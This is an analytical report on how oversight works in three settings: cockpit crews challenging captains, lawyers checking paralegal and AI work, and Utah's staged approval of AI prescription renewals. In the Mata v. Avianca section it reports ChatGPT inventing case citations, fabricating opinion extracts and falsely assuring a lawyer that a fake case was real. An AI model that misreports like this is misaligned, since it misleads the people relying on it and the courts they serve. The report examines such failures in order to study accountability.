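There are also too few accidents to compare airlines with and without a programme. The GAO's *Human Factors*, a report by the auditing office of the US Congress, counted 169 accidents at the ten largest American airlines from 1983 to 1995. Pilot performance contributed to about 30% of them, or around four a year across the ten airlines. A programme that prevented a quarter of those would be well worth having, but a reduction of one accident a year would be almost impossible to distinguish from luck.

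The case for the training therefore rests mostly on the accident reports and the changes in behaviour. That evidence seems enough to justify the training, which is cheap compared with a crash, but not enough to say precisely how many lives it has saved.

### Speaking up and being heard

Many crew members still keep quiet. In *Silence that may kill when aircrew members don't speak up and why* (2012), Bienefeld and Grote surveyed 1,751 aircrew, who said they had stayed silent on half of the occasions when they had something to say about safety. Their main reasons were fear of damaging relationships, fear of punishment and pressure to keep the operation moving. In another survey, most of the pilots said that as first officers they had held back safety information or been silenced after sharing it.

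*Safety Voice and Safety Listening During Aviation Accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) analysed 14,128 turns of conversation from cockpit recordings of 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. Somebody voiced a safety concern in all but two of the accidents. The others' responses varied, and some concerns met with a denial or no answer.

These results are compatible because they count different things. Bienefeld and Grote asked about each occasion, and most of those flights presumably landed safely. Noort and colleagues counted an accident if anyone voiced even one concern, and on flight 8509 the engineer spoke but the first officer did not. The results also depend on what counts as voicing a concern. A mild remark about fuel qualifies, but the NTSB treated the remarks on flight 173 as a failure to challenge the captain properly.

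Teaching junior pilots to speak up therefore deals with only part of the problem. *Safety listening in high-risk situations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) examined 45 transcripts of flight-deck conversation and found that crews who engage with a concern can build a shared, accurate picture of the danger. The captain of flight 173 acknowledged what he heard about the fuel. If he had asked the engineer how many minutes were left, the answer would probably have ended the discussion about the landing gear.

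### Why the captain still decides

None of these changes gave the first officer an equal vote. With equal votes, two pilots who disagreed would be tied, and they may have only seconds to settle it. If they act on different plans, they may push the controls in opposite directions. Airlines, regulators and courts also want one person to answer for the flight.

A captain who gives up too much authority is dangerous as well. In poor visibility in Detroit in December 1990, a DC-9 taxied onto an active runway without clearance, and a Boeing 727 that was taking off hit it. The NTSB's findings, which the 1994 study quotes, included "a virtual reversal of roles" between the DC-9's pilots, neither of whom stopped the aircraft.

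The duty to challenge fits with a single decision-maker because it mostly governs what the captain has to hear. Before a decision, the others say what they know and what they would do. Afterwards, they watch whether the plan is working. The captain can reject their advice but has to deal with it, ideally by checking the fact in dispute. The others can take the decision away only in circumstances that the airline has defined beforehand, such as an unstable approach or an incapacitated captain. (AI companies face a similar choice when they write rules for how a system should voice disagreement.)

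The captain remains accountable for the flight, but a crew member's silence about a danger now counts as an error too. The NTSB gave the captain's inattention to the fuel as the probable cause of the flight 173 accident, and listed the other two crew members' failure to grasp the danger or get their concern across as a contributing factor. The duty to speak up is a heavy burden for a junior pilot whose working life depends on getting along with captains. Many crew members fear that speaking up will lead to punishment or damage relationships, so an airline that imposes this duty also has to protect the people who carry it out.

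### When the crew trusts the machine

Pilots have to challenge automation as well. Nobody worries about offending an autopilot, so the usual obstacle here is automation bias.

In July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a sea wall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three passengers died. The pilot flying had expected the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power automatically, to maintain the speed, but it was in a mode that did not. Three pilots were in the cockpit, including an instructor responsible for monitoring, yet the speed fell far below the target before they tried to climb away. Any of them could have called for a go-around much earlier, but the right to challenge only helps when a pilot notices that something is wrong.

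In 1994 the NTSB hoped that cockpit automation would improve monitoring. But somebody still has to act on an alarm, and the captain of flight 8509 did not respond to the one in his cockpit.

The crew that had flown the same aircraft to Stansted earlier that day did respond to the alarm. According to *Boeing 747-2B5F, HL-7451* (2000), an early bulletin from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, it went off after they left Tashkent. The captain compared his indicator with the first officer's and the standby instrument, saw that his own was wrong, and told the first officer to take control. He then switched his indicator to another source of data, and the alarm stopped.

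That crew was flying in daylight and clear of cloud, which made the fault much easier to recognise. The same check would have worked at night, because the standby instrument had its own gyroscope and power supply and did not share the fault.

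## Paralegals and the lawyer's signature

A paralegal does legal work, such as researching a point of law or drafting a contract, without being a lawyer. In most American states, paralegals need no licence, and no professional regulator can discipline them. The lawyer who uses their work is responsible for it, and if the work is filed in court, a lawyer has to sign it. Airlines made checking the captain part of the first officer's job, but the legal profession put almost all the duty of checking on the lawyer. Since 2023, judges have held lawyers to the same duty when they file text that an AI system wrote.

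### From typing to research

American law offices began to use paralegals in the late 1960s, when the law was becoming more complex and many people could not afford a lawyer. Many of the first were experienced legal secretaries whom lawyers trained on the job, according to *A Brief History of the Paralegal Profession* (McCabe, 2007). The number of formal paralegal programmes grew from 31 in 1973 to more than 1,000 by 2007.

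The American Bar Association (ABA), the main national association of lawyers, issued an ethics opinion on delegation in 1967. It let a lawyer give a nonlawyer any task except advising clients about the law, appearing in court or otherwise practising law directly, provided the lawyer "takes the work and vouches for it to the client". The *ABA Model Guidelines for the Utilization of Paralegal Services* (2018) follow the same principle. They let a lawyer delegate almost anything that the law does not reserve for lawyers, but the lawyer must still take responsibility for accepting a client, setting the fee and giving a legal opinion.

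Paralegals now do much of what junior lawyers do. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* reports 376,200 jobs in 2024 and lists legal research and drafting among the main duties. It projects almost no growth by 2034, partly because AI may reduce the demand for people to do that work.

States disagree about how much a lawyer can delegate to a paralegal. Connecticut and Florida let a paralegal handle the closing of a house sale with no supervising lawyer present, as long as the paralegal gives no legal advice. Georgia treats a closing as the practice of law and forbids this.

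A lawyer is supposed to make sure that a paralegal is trained for a task, follow its progress and review the result. In a 1998 case, a paralegal failed to serve a subpoena on the other parties to a lawsuit. The lawyer blamed her, but a federal court in Pennsylvania sanctioned the lawyer, who had neither checked her training nor supervised her properly.

### When a lawyer answers for an assistant

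The ABA's Model Rule 5.3 covers the supervision of nonlawyers. The model rules take effect only when a state adopts them, but almost every state has adopted some version. Kansas Courts' *Rule 5.3 Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance* has three clauses.

Clause (a) requires partners and other managers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has measures, such as training and procedures, that give reasonable assurance that its nonlawyers act compatibly with lawyers' professional duties.

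Clause (b) requires a lawyer who directly supervises a nonlawyer to make reasonable efforts to ensure that person's conduct is compatible with those duties.

Clause (c) makes a lawyer responsible for the nonlawyer's conduct itself if that conduct would have broken the rules had a lawyer done it. Suppose a paralegal signs a client's name on a sworn statement because the client is abroad. A lawyer who told her to do it, or who finds out and approves it, is responsible. So is a manager or direct supervisor who learns of it in time to prevent or reduce the harm and does nothing. If no lawyer knew, clause (c) does not apply, and the only question is whether the firm's measures and supervision were reasonable.

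Lawyers therefore do not break Rule 5.3 every time an assistant does something wrong. The client may still be able to sue the firm, much as a patient can sue a physician for carelessly supervising a nurse practitioner, but professional discipline under clause (c) depends on what the lawyer knew. Clause (c) alone would reward lawyers for not checking their assistants' work, which is why the duties to supervise in (a) and (b) matter.

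In 2012 the ABA changed one word in the rule's title, from "assistants" to "assistance". It also expanded the official comments to cover services outside the firm, such as a company that manages documents or stores client files online. ABA Journal's *Changes to Model Ethics Rules Clarify Lawyers' Obligations When Using Outsourcing* reports that the ABA was responding to the growth of outsourcing and did not change the text of the rules. The committee behind the paralegal guidelines thought the change made no difference to paralegals.

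The new word made the rule easier to apply to AI, which is more like a service than an assistant. The rule still fits AI imperfectly, because it refers throughout to a "nonlawyer" and "the person's conduct". Clause (c) fits especially poorly, since a lawyer who pastes in a chatbot's research usually doesn't know that anything is wrong with it. Not every jurisdiction has adopted the new word. The D.C. Court of Appeals (2026) invited comments on amendments to its version, whose title still refers to "assistants".

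Rule 5.3 gives the paralegal no power to challenge the lawyer. A paralegal who notices that a brief misstates a case can mention it, but the rule does not require the lawyer to respond, and she has no recognised way to stop the filing.

### Licensing the role itself

Another approach is to license paralegals, with their own scope of practice and disciplinary process. Clients can then hire a paralegal directly, and the paralegal is responsible for the work.

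Ontario has done this since 2007. Its licensed paralegals handle matters such as small claims, traffic offences and tribunal hearings, where they can do nearly everything a lawyer can, including conducting trials. Law Times' *LSO 2024 annual report cites more interlocutory suspensions and summary hearings* gives 11,488 licensed paralegals in 2024, of whom 4,332 were providing legal services. The province had 60,590 licensed lawyers, of whom 45,109 were practising.

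The Law Society of Ontario (2025), which regulates both professions, received complaints about 3.8% of paralegals and 4% of lawyers in 2024. However, a much smaller share of paralegals than of lawyers is in practice. If the percentages cover all licence holders and the complaints concern only those in practice, about 10% of practising paralegals were the subject of a complaint, compared with about 5% of practising lawyers. Complaints are also as poor a measure of quality here as they are for nurse practitioners. Ontario's figures still suggest that a large licensed profession can operate for years without drawing many complaints.

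Washington was the first American state to try something similar. Its Supreme Court created the role of *limited license legal technician* in 2012 and issued the first licences in 2015. Technicians could prepare documents for divorce and custody cases, explain the procedure and advise clients, but at first they could not negotiate with the other side or help clients in court. In 2019 the Supreme Court let them negotiate, sit with clients at certain hearings and answer the judge's questions.

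The entry requirements were demanding. Solomon and Smith's *The Surprising Success of Washington State's Limited License Legal Technician Program* lists an associate degree with paralegal courses, further courses in family law, three exams and, originally, 3,000 hours of work under a lawyer. Technicians also had to carry malpractice insurance, which Washington does not require of lawyers.

In June 2020 the court voted to close the programme to new entrants. In *Washington Supreme Court Votes to Sunset the Limited License Legal Technicians Program*, Chief Justice Stephens (2020) said on behalf of the majority that the reasons were the cost of sustaining the programme and the small number of people interested in it. ABA Journal's *Washington Supreme Court sunsets limited license program for nonlawyers* reports that fewer than 40 technicians were active that May.

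Justice Barbara Madsen wrote in dissent that the programme took less than 1% of the state bar's budget, and that the court had abolished a professional licence at a single meeting without consulting any licence holders. Solomon and Smith put the cost at $1.3 million over seven years, or about $7 a year for each lawyer, and counted more than 200 students preparing for the licence. They blame lawyers who feared losing business, and note that two justices who had voted to expand the role in 2019 had since retired.

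The cost argument looks weak. The court had better grounds for worrying about low numbers, since so few people had qualified in five years, but the court itself had refused to open new areas of practice. After the vote, people hurried to qualify before the final deadline of July 2023. *Lame-duck legal tech profession is in demand* (Bullock, 2023) reported 94 active technicians that September.

The quality of their work is harder to judge. Solomon and Smith interviewed more than twenty people, including clients, judges and technicians, and most were enthusiastic. A teacher who had spent over $20,000 on a lawyer without reaching trial paid a technician about $4,000 to help her prepare. One judge thought technicians cut the length of trials by about a third, compared with trials where a party had no help. But interviews cannot establish how technicians compare with lawyers, and the court's decision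 halted the full evaluation that might have.

Technicians had faced only two complaints in seven years when Solomon and Smith wrote, and the bar had dismissed both. In 2025 alone, when 70 technicians held active licences, there were 16 grievances against them and one technician was suspended, according to the Washington State Bar Association's *2025 Snapshot* (2026). That is about 23 grievances per hundred technicians, compared with 6.5 per hundred active lawyers. The comparison is rough, since several grievances may concern the same person. Family lawyers would also be a fairer comparison than lawyers in general, because all technicians work in family law, where an angry former spouse may well complain.

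In February 2025 the state senate voted 49–0 to ask the court to restore the licence (Washington State Senate, *Senate Bill Report SJM 8006*, 2025). The request was back in a senate committee in March 2026 (LegiList, *SJM 8006*).

Other states went ahead anyway. Utah's licensed paralegal practitioners work on family, debt and eviction cases. At first they could draft documents and negotiate but not speak in court. Arizona's legal paraprofessionals can represent clients in court in several areas, including family law and minor criminal cases. Colorado Legal Regulation describes a similar licence for family cases.

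All these schemes need a licence holder who can lose a livelihood. Suspending a technician protects her clients and takes away her income, so the threat of suspension gives her a reason to be careful. A regulator could ban an AI tool, but the ban would punish only its maker and users. The ABA has instead treated AI much like assistants and outside services, and left lawyers responsible.

### What lawyers have to check

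The ABA published Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI on 29 July 2024. Muchman (2024) describes it as guidance on lawyers' ethical obligations. It is advice about existing rules and does not bind the states.

Under the opinion, lawyers should understand what a particular tool can and cannot do, though they need not become experts. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task. Before filing anything in court, they must look for and correct citations to nonexistent cases, misstatements of the law and misleading arguments. The opinion makes no exception to this prior review for tools with a good record.

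Other work may need less review. If a lawyer wants an AI tool to summarise many long contracts, under the opinion she can test it on a smaller set first. If she compares those summaries with the contracts and finds them accurate, she does not have to read every remaining contract.

This is sensible, but a small test proves less than it seems to. A tool that got one summary in seven wrong would still produce 20 correct summaries in a row about one time in twenty. The sample also has to resemble the rest of the summaries, and the maker may update the tool after the test.

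Under the opinion, a lawyer also needs a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. Under Rule 5.3 and the matching rule for junior lawyers, managers must set a clear policy on AI, and supervisors must make sure that staff are trained and follow it. They must also review the vendor's security and terms.

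Lawyers can charge for the time they spend checking an AI tool's work, so they are at least not penalised for being careful. If a lawyer spends 15 minutes giving a tool the facts for a court document, she can bill for those 15 minutes and for the time she spends reviewing the draft, but not for the hours she saved.

Later guidance has mostly repeated the duty to verify. The Texas bar's ethics committee took a similar position in Opinion 705 in February 2025. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* describes a 2026 change to one state's court rules that requires filings to include verification that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". This requirement is clearer and more specific than a general duty of care. But a real case cited with the right page number can still fail to support the argument, and a lawyer has to read it to find out.

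The output of specialised tools still needs checking. The same review cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that leading AI legal research tools gave false or misleading answers 17% to 33% of the time, even though they retrieve real legal documents before answering.

### Mata v. Avianca

In federal court, the lawyer who signs a filing has a duty to check it. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every written motion. By presenting the motion to the court, the lawyer certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, he believes its legal arguments have a proper basis. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that only the individual who signed, not his firm, could be punished under the rule as it then stood. A 1993 amendment made the firm jointly responsible in all but exceptional circumstances.

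The first widely publicised case of AI-generated citations tested both parts of the rule. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca moved the case to federal court and argued he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, was not admitted to that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca became the lawyer of record while Schwartz kept doing the work.

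Schwartz asked ChatGPT for cases that would help Mata, and it invented several. LoDuca signed the resulting brief on 1 March 2023 without reading any of the cases in it. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find the cases.

The judge, Kevin Castel, ordered LoDuca to produce copies of the opinions. Schwartz went back to ChatGPT, which generated what looked like extracts, and LoDuca filed those too. Schwartz had also tried to check whether one of the cases was real by asking ChatGPT, the source of the error, and it replied that the case was real.

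In June 2023 Castel held the two lawyers and their firm jointly liable for a $5,000 fine. He also ordered the lawyers to write to Mata and to each real judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. Mata's claim failed separately because he had sued too late.

Schwartz said he had not known that ChatGPT could make up cases. Castel accepted that lawyers may use AI, but held that the rules make them responsible for ensuring the accuracy of what they file. LoDuca argued in his defence that he had trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years. That explains why he didn't check the filing, but it doesn't replace the inquiry he had to make himself.

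Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they stood by the cases after Avianca had questioned them, and he wrote that things would have looked quite different had they owned up in March. An honest mistake with an unfamiliar tool might have brought a milder response in 2023, but judges have since become less patient. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000, ordered a three-hour course on AI, and wrote that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse".

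### When several people handle the text

LoDuca knew who had done his research, but in *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance case, the people who finished the brief did not know that AI had been involved.

A lawyer at one of the plaintiff's two law firms used several AI tools, including products made for legal research, to prepare an outline. He sent it to lawyers at the other firm, K&L Gates, who worked its contents into the brief. They did not ask how he had produced it, and nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

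Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to manage part of the case, found some of the brief's authorities persuasive and looked them up. He could not find two of them, so he asked K&L Gates about them. The lawyers removed those two and sent a new version that still contained other errors from the outline.

In May 2025 Wilner ordered the two firms to pay about $31,100 between them, threw out the briefs and refused the request they supported. He chose not to punish any individual, as the lawyers had fully admitted their part. The firm that had not used AI was still liable because it had filed text it had not checked. Its client also lost the request, although she had done nothing wrong.

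Wilner's decision also shows how the need to check a draft can become less obvious as it passes between people. The first lawyer knew that an AI tool had written the outline and could have treated it as a rough start. The second firm received it from a colleague and had reason to assume that a lawyer had already done the research. Each side could believe that the other was responsible for checking it.

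In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a prison case in Alabama, a lawyer at the firm Butler Snow drafted two motions. A colleague reviewed the drafts and added citations from ChatGPT without checking them. The first lawyer then filed the motions without checking the additions. The head of their practice group, whose name was also in the signature block, had left that work to the others.

In July 2025 Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also ordered them to show her order to their clients, and to the opposing lawyers and judges in their other cases. She did not punish the firm, which had warned its lawyers about AI and had a policy that should have prevented the problem. Her reasoning about the firm resembles Rule 5.3(a), which requires reasonable measures from managers, not perfect results.

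Manasco thought fines had stopped working, given how many similar cases she could cite. Rough figures suggest why. Looking up 27 citations at five minutes each takes two and a quarter hours, or $900 of a lawyer's time at $400 an hour. If the lawyer expects a 1% chance of a $5,000 fine, the expected cost of not checking is only $50. Losing a client and having to tell every other judge about it is a much stronger deterrent.

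### Whether the signature works

The lawyer's signature makes clear who is accountable. In all three cases, a lawyer had filed the document without making a proper inquiry, so the court did not need to work out how the software had failed or how much blame its maker deserved. (Courts have also been unwilling to let companies blame their own chatbots for misleading customers.) A firm that lets an AI agent process invoices has no equally clear rule about who is accountable.

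The signature is much less effective at making people check. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material that AI had invented. NPR (2025) reported 206 cases in July 2025. By 10 October 2026 the database listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill AI.

These figures do not show that lawyers are becoming more careless. Many of the cases involve people who represented themselves and had no law licence at risk. More people now use AI, and judges and opponents have learned to look for its mistakes. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* also leaves out false citations that no court has addressed, so nobody knows what share of AI-assisted filings contain them. But the cases have continued, so a personal signature has not been enough to stop the problem, even with penalties and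 wide publicity. The programmer Simon Willison wrote about the Avianca case in 2023 and hoped it would deter other lawyers from making the same mistake, but in *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025) he called that hope naive.

Senior lawyers could once skim a list of citations and reasonably assume that someone had looked them up, because it was hard to give a case's name, court, year and page without having found it somewhere. An AI system can produce an equally detailed citation for a case that doesn't exist, so lawyers who still make that assumption may be relying on research that nobody did.

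Several names on a document do not help if each person relies on the others, as the Alabama lawyers did. Naming one person to open every cited case, and to record having done so before anyone signs, would probably be more useful. The lawyer who signs would remain responsible, but could rely on that record rather than on trust alone. Nobody has yet shown how much such a step reduces errors, and people can record a check they never made, just as some physicians sign agreements with nurse practitioners whose patients they never see.

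The checks that worked in the Avianca and State Farm cases came from outside the firms that wrote the briefs. Avianca's lawyers had good reason to look up cases that would have defeated their client, and Wilner wanted to read the ones that had interested him. Neither had to worry about offending the author. But such checks burden the people who make them. Judge Linda Kevins of New York, whom AFP also quotes, pointed out that invented cases waste the other side's money and the court's time.

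They also exist only because a lawsuit has an opponent and a judge. Years may pass before anyone has a reason to question a will or a lease, and by then the client may be unable to correct it.

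## Utah's staged approval of AI prescribing

In 2026 Utah became the first American state to let an AI system take part in renewing prescriptions, and later that year it approved a system that issues new prescriptions. In each pilot, a doctor must at first approve every prescription before it reaches a pharmacy. If the results are good enough, Utah plans to have doctors check prescriptions after they have gone out, and eventually check only a sample, while keeping a doctor's name on every prescription. Judges, by contrast, expect a lawyer to verify every citation however reliable the AI tool has been.

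The first company to take part was Doctronic, which runs a free medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. A 2024 law created the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office and an industry's regulator can together set aside a state rule for one company for a limited time, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the pilot on 6 January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*.

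### What the system may renew

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms. Despite the title, the agreement is final, and the parties signed it in October 2025. It lets Doctronic's system renew a Utah resident's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system may not start a new drug or change a dose.

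The agreement lists about 190 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled substances, such as opioids. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list also leaves out injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is not strict, because the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the memorandum mentions kidney tests, and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust by blood test.

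Suppose a woman is about to run out of blood pressure tablets and cannot see a doctor for two months. She proves her identity online and uploads a photograph of the bottle. The system checks a national pharmacy database to see whether her dose has since changed. It then asks whether the drug is working and about any side effects, new illnesses, allergies or other medicines. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, it sends the renewal to her pharmacy.

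The system must pass the patient's case to a doctor if the dose in the database is different, her answers conflict, or something suggests a complication. She can also ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a doctor, though that doctor works for Doctronic.

Much depends on what the patient knows and remembers to mention. Her own doctor might have a recent blood test showing that her kidneys are getting worse, but the pharmacy database would not. The memorandum concedes that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, but argues that many human prescribers work without it. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of renewals with little individual review, and a Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill of most drugs without asking the prescriber.

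That is a fair point, especially since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and may otherwise get no renewal at all. But an emergency refill covers a short gap, while Doctronic's patients can renew more than once before they have to see a clinician. As a compromise, the office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records or accept a free video visit, and note the reason if they refuse both.

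### The doctor named on the prescription

The agreement works mainly through promises not to enforce the law. Utah's licensing division will not treat Doctronic's renewals as unlicensed practice, and it relaxed some telehealth rules. It also promised not to discipline the named prescribing doctor for unprofessional conduct, as long as that doctor only relied on the system and had no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider.

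The last promise weakens the named doctor as a safeguard. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes that doctor as "an accountable practitioner behind every order", subject to unchanged licensing standards. Yet under the agreement Doctronic signed, the division would not discipline a doctor merely for being named on a bad renewal, though the doctor could still be sued. While doctors approve every renewal in advance, at least one of them has read the case. Later, the named doctor might never hear of the patient, like a physician who signs an agreement with a nurse practitioner and never sees her work.

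The agreement preserves patients' right to sue, and it requires Doctronic to cover any claims against the state agencies involved. But the company's terms of service told patients that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". They also denied that any doctor-patient relationship existed and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A *JAMA Health Forum* article in March questioned who would be accountable for errors if the company disclaimed liability, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). (Michelle Mello, who teaches health policy and law at Stanford, is among the state's advisers.)

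In May the office proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. It now says that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and that, before enrolling a patient, they must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. The October 2025 agreement contains no such insurance requirement, so the requirement binds Doctronic only if a later change added it. Self-insurance covers a claim only if the company has the money, and a seriously injured patient could easily win more than a young company can pay.

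### From every case to a sample

Under the signed agreement, the first stage covers the first 250 patients, and a Utah-licensed doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second stage, the system sends renewals for the next 1,000 patients directly to the pharmacy, and doctors review all of them afterwards. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month. Every quarter they also examine the cases passed to doctors, and every year they examine the system's overall performance.

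The agreement originally required doctors to review renewals for the first 250 patients overall, whatever they were taking, although Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that the requirement was 250 renewals in each drug class. The state has since changed the rule so that each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the office's approval.

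The new rule is much safer. Under the old one, blood thinners would have moved to the second stage with everything else even if only ten of the 250 patients took them. Medical educators would object to the old rule for the same reason that they assess trainees one activity at a time.

The agreement lists the rate at which doctors concur with the system as a benchmark but does not set a minimum. In a sister pilot, Legion Health's system for renewing psychiatric medicines must reach a rate above 98% in its first 250 requests and above 99% in the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. A published minimum lets outsiders see whether a system has passed. Without one, the office can still refuse to let Doctronic advance, but it can also accept a mediocre result.

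In the latest report on Doctronic, from July 2026, the company was still in the first stage. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that doctors were reviewing every renewal and that the company expected to move to automated renewals soon. The original 12-month period ended in October 2026, and any continuation needed a new decision by the state.

### How much 250 clean cases can prove

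If doctors check 250 renewals and find no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be above zero, because a rare error may not have come up.

If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no error in 250 cases is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰. When *p* is 1.2%, that chance is about 5%. So 250 cases without an error give 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1.2%. A shortcut called the rule of three estimates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of error-free cases. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

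| Cases with no serious error | Highest rate still compatible, at 95% confidence | Serious errors at that rate in 10,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. The limits are much higher for a small group of drugs. If ten cases involving blood thinners had no serious errors, the serious error rate for those drugs could still be as high as about 26%.

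The limits also hold only if doctors notice every serious error. If they notice only half, each limit doubles, and 250 cases with no noticed serious errors are compatible with a rate as high as 2.4%. The cases may also not be independent, because the revised rule counts prescriptions instead of patients, and some of the 250 may come from the same people. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug.

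Later sampling is better at detecting a general decline than rare, dangerous errors. If ten of 10,000 renewals in a month were dangerous, a random 5% sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample about 35% of the time. Patients and pharmacists would have to report most of the rest, and a patient harmed by a drug may not connect the harm to the renewal.

### The first five months

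Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to doctors, who considered the referral right in 69% of those cases and overly cautious in the rest.

In a typical thousand requests, the system would recommend 720 renewals, and the first doctor would hold back about 65 of them to ask for more information. A second doctor reviewed such cases and usually thought the extra information was unnecessary. At least one doctor found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended cases, leaving about 22 where neither did.

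The 91% is the more informative figure because a second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had not approved, which could raise the score but never lower it. Nobody reported how a second doctor would have judged the 655 renewals that the first one approved. By Legion's standard, 91% would clearly fail and 97% would also fall short, though the two companies may measure agreement differently.

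The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, the company whose product they were judging. They disagreed with the system in 9% of cases, which is some reassurance that they were reading them. But they judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If it failed to ask about fainting and the patient didn't mention it, the doctor could wrongly agree with the system. Clinicians are also prone to automation bias, so some of the agreement may reflect trust in the recommendation.

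The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated set of slides that state officials prepared for the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with one another. This suggests that the system's judgement is within the normal range for doctors working from the same file. It does not show that the patients did well, and doctors who make the same routine mistake will also agree with one another.

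Evidence on patients was still thin. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents from Doctronic or the public. Doctronic had rated the risk from disagreements between its system and its doctors as minor to moderate at most. An outside team had found weaknesses when it tried to make the system misbehave, but the office thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit, because it planned to measure most benefits at later stages.

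The pre-launch evidence was even less direct. Doctronic's application relied on a study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the system's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Planning urgent-care treatment is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another 90 days, and the company's two founders co-authored the study.

Adam Oskowitz, the other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases in which it had been too cautious. The same thousand requests would include about 87 of those cases, but also about 193 that doctors agreed a person should handle, and a less cautious system might approve some of them. After such a change, the doctors' earlier reviews would apply to a version that patients were no longer using.

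### The medical board objects

The state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had begun. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter making a "strong recommendation" that the state suspend it at once. They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because a doctor has to consider whether the dose is still right and the drug is still working (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Without that assessment, they argued, a patient who keeps renewing may spend years on outdated treatment. Doctors also use an expiring prescription to bring patients in and check on other things, according to the Stanford summary.

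The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the state's AI office said in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They described the board's role as advisory and objected that its members had written the letter outside a public meeting, contrary to the purpose of the state's open meetings law.

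The point about doctors' approval was a good answer in April, but it will no longer apply once the second stage begins. The board mainly objected to renewals without a doctor's assessment, which the later stages would allow.

The procedural complaint did not last long, as the board ratified the letter unanimously in a public meeting on 21 May (Utah Medical Board, *Meeting Minutes*, 2026). Two public representatives at the meeting explained why they had not signed it in April. The board also voted to seek a joint meeting with the AI office.

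The board, which licenses Utah's doctors, therefore had only a weak right to challenge the pilot program, weaker than that of a first officer who calls for a go-around. It could object publicly, but it could not stop or delay the program. Only the people who had approved the program could stop it. The board's chair, Alan Smith, speaking for himself, told ABC News that members had essentially been told "no, you don't have a say in it".

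Even so, the objections changed the pilot. After members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about particular drugs, the state removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets. The office proposed that patients on certain blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before every renewal and see a doctor after about 90 days. It also set up a working group with the board and began an independent evaluation. Several of these measures would have been sensible from the start, which supports the board's complaint that the state should have consulted it earlier.

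### First prescriptions for acne

In autumn 2026 the state went further and let an AI system choose a patient's first treatment. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a Nolla Health app that prescribes creams and gels to adults with acne. The app uses photographs of the face and structured questions to choose only from preapproved treatments. It may not prescribe pills or treat severe acne, and it must block or refer patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding.

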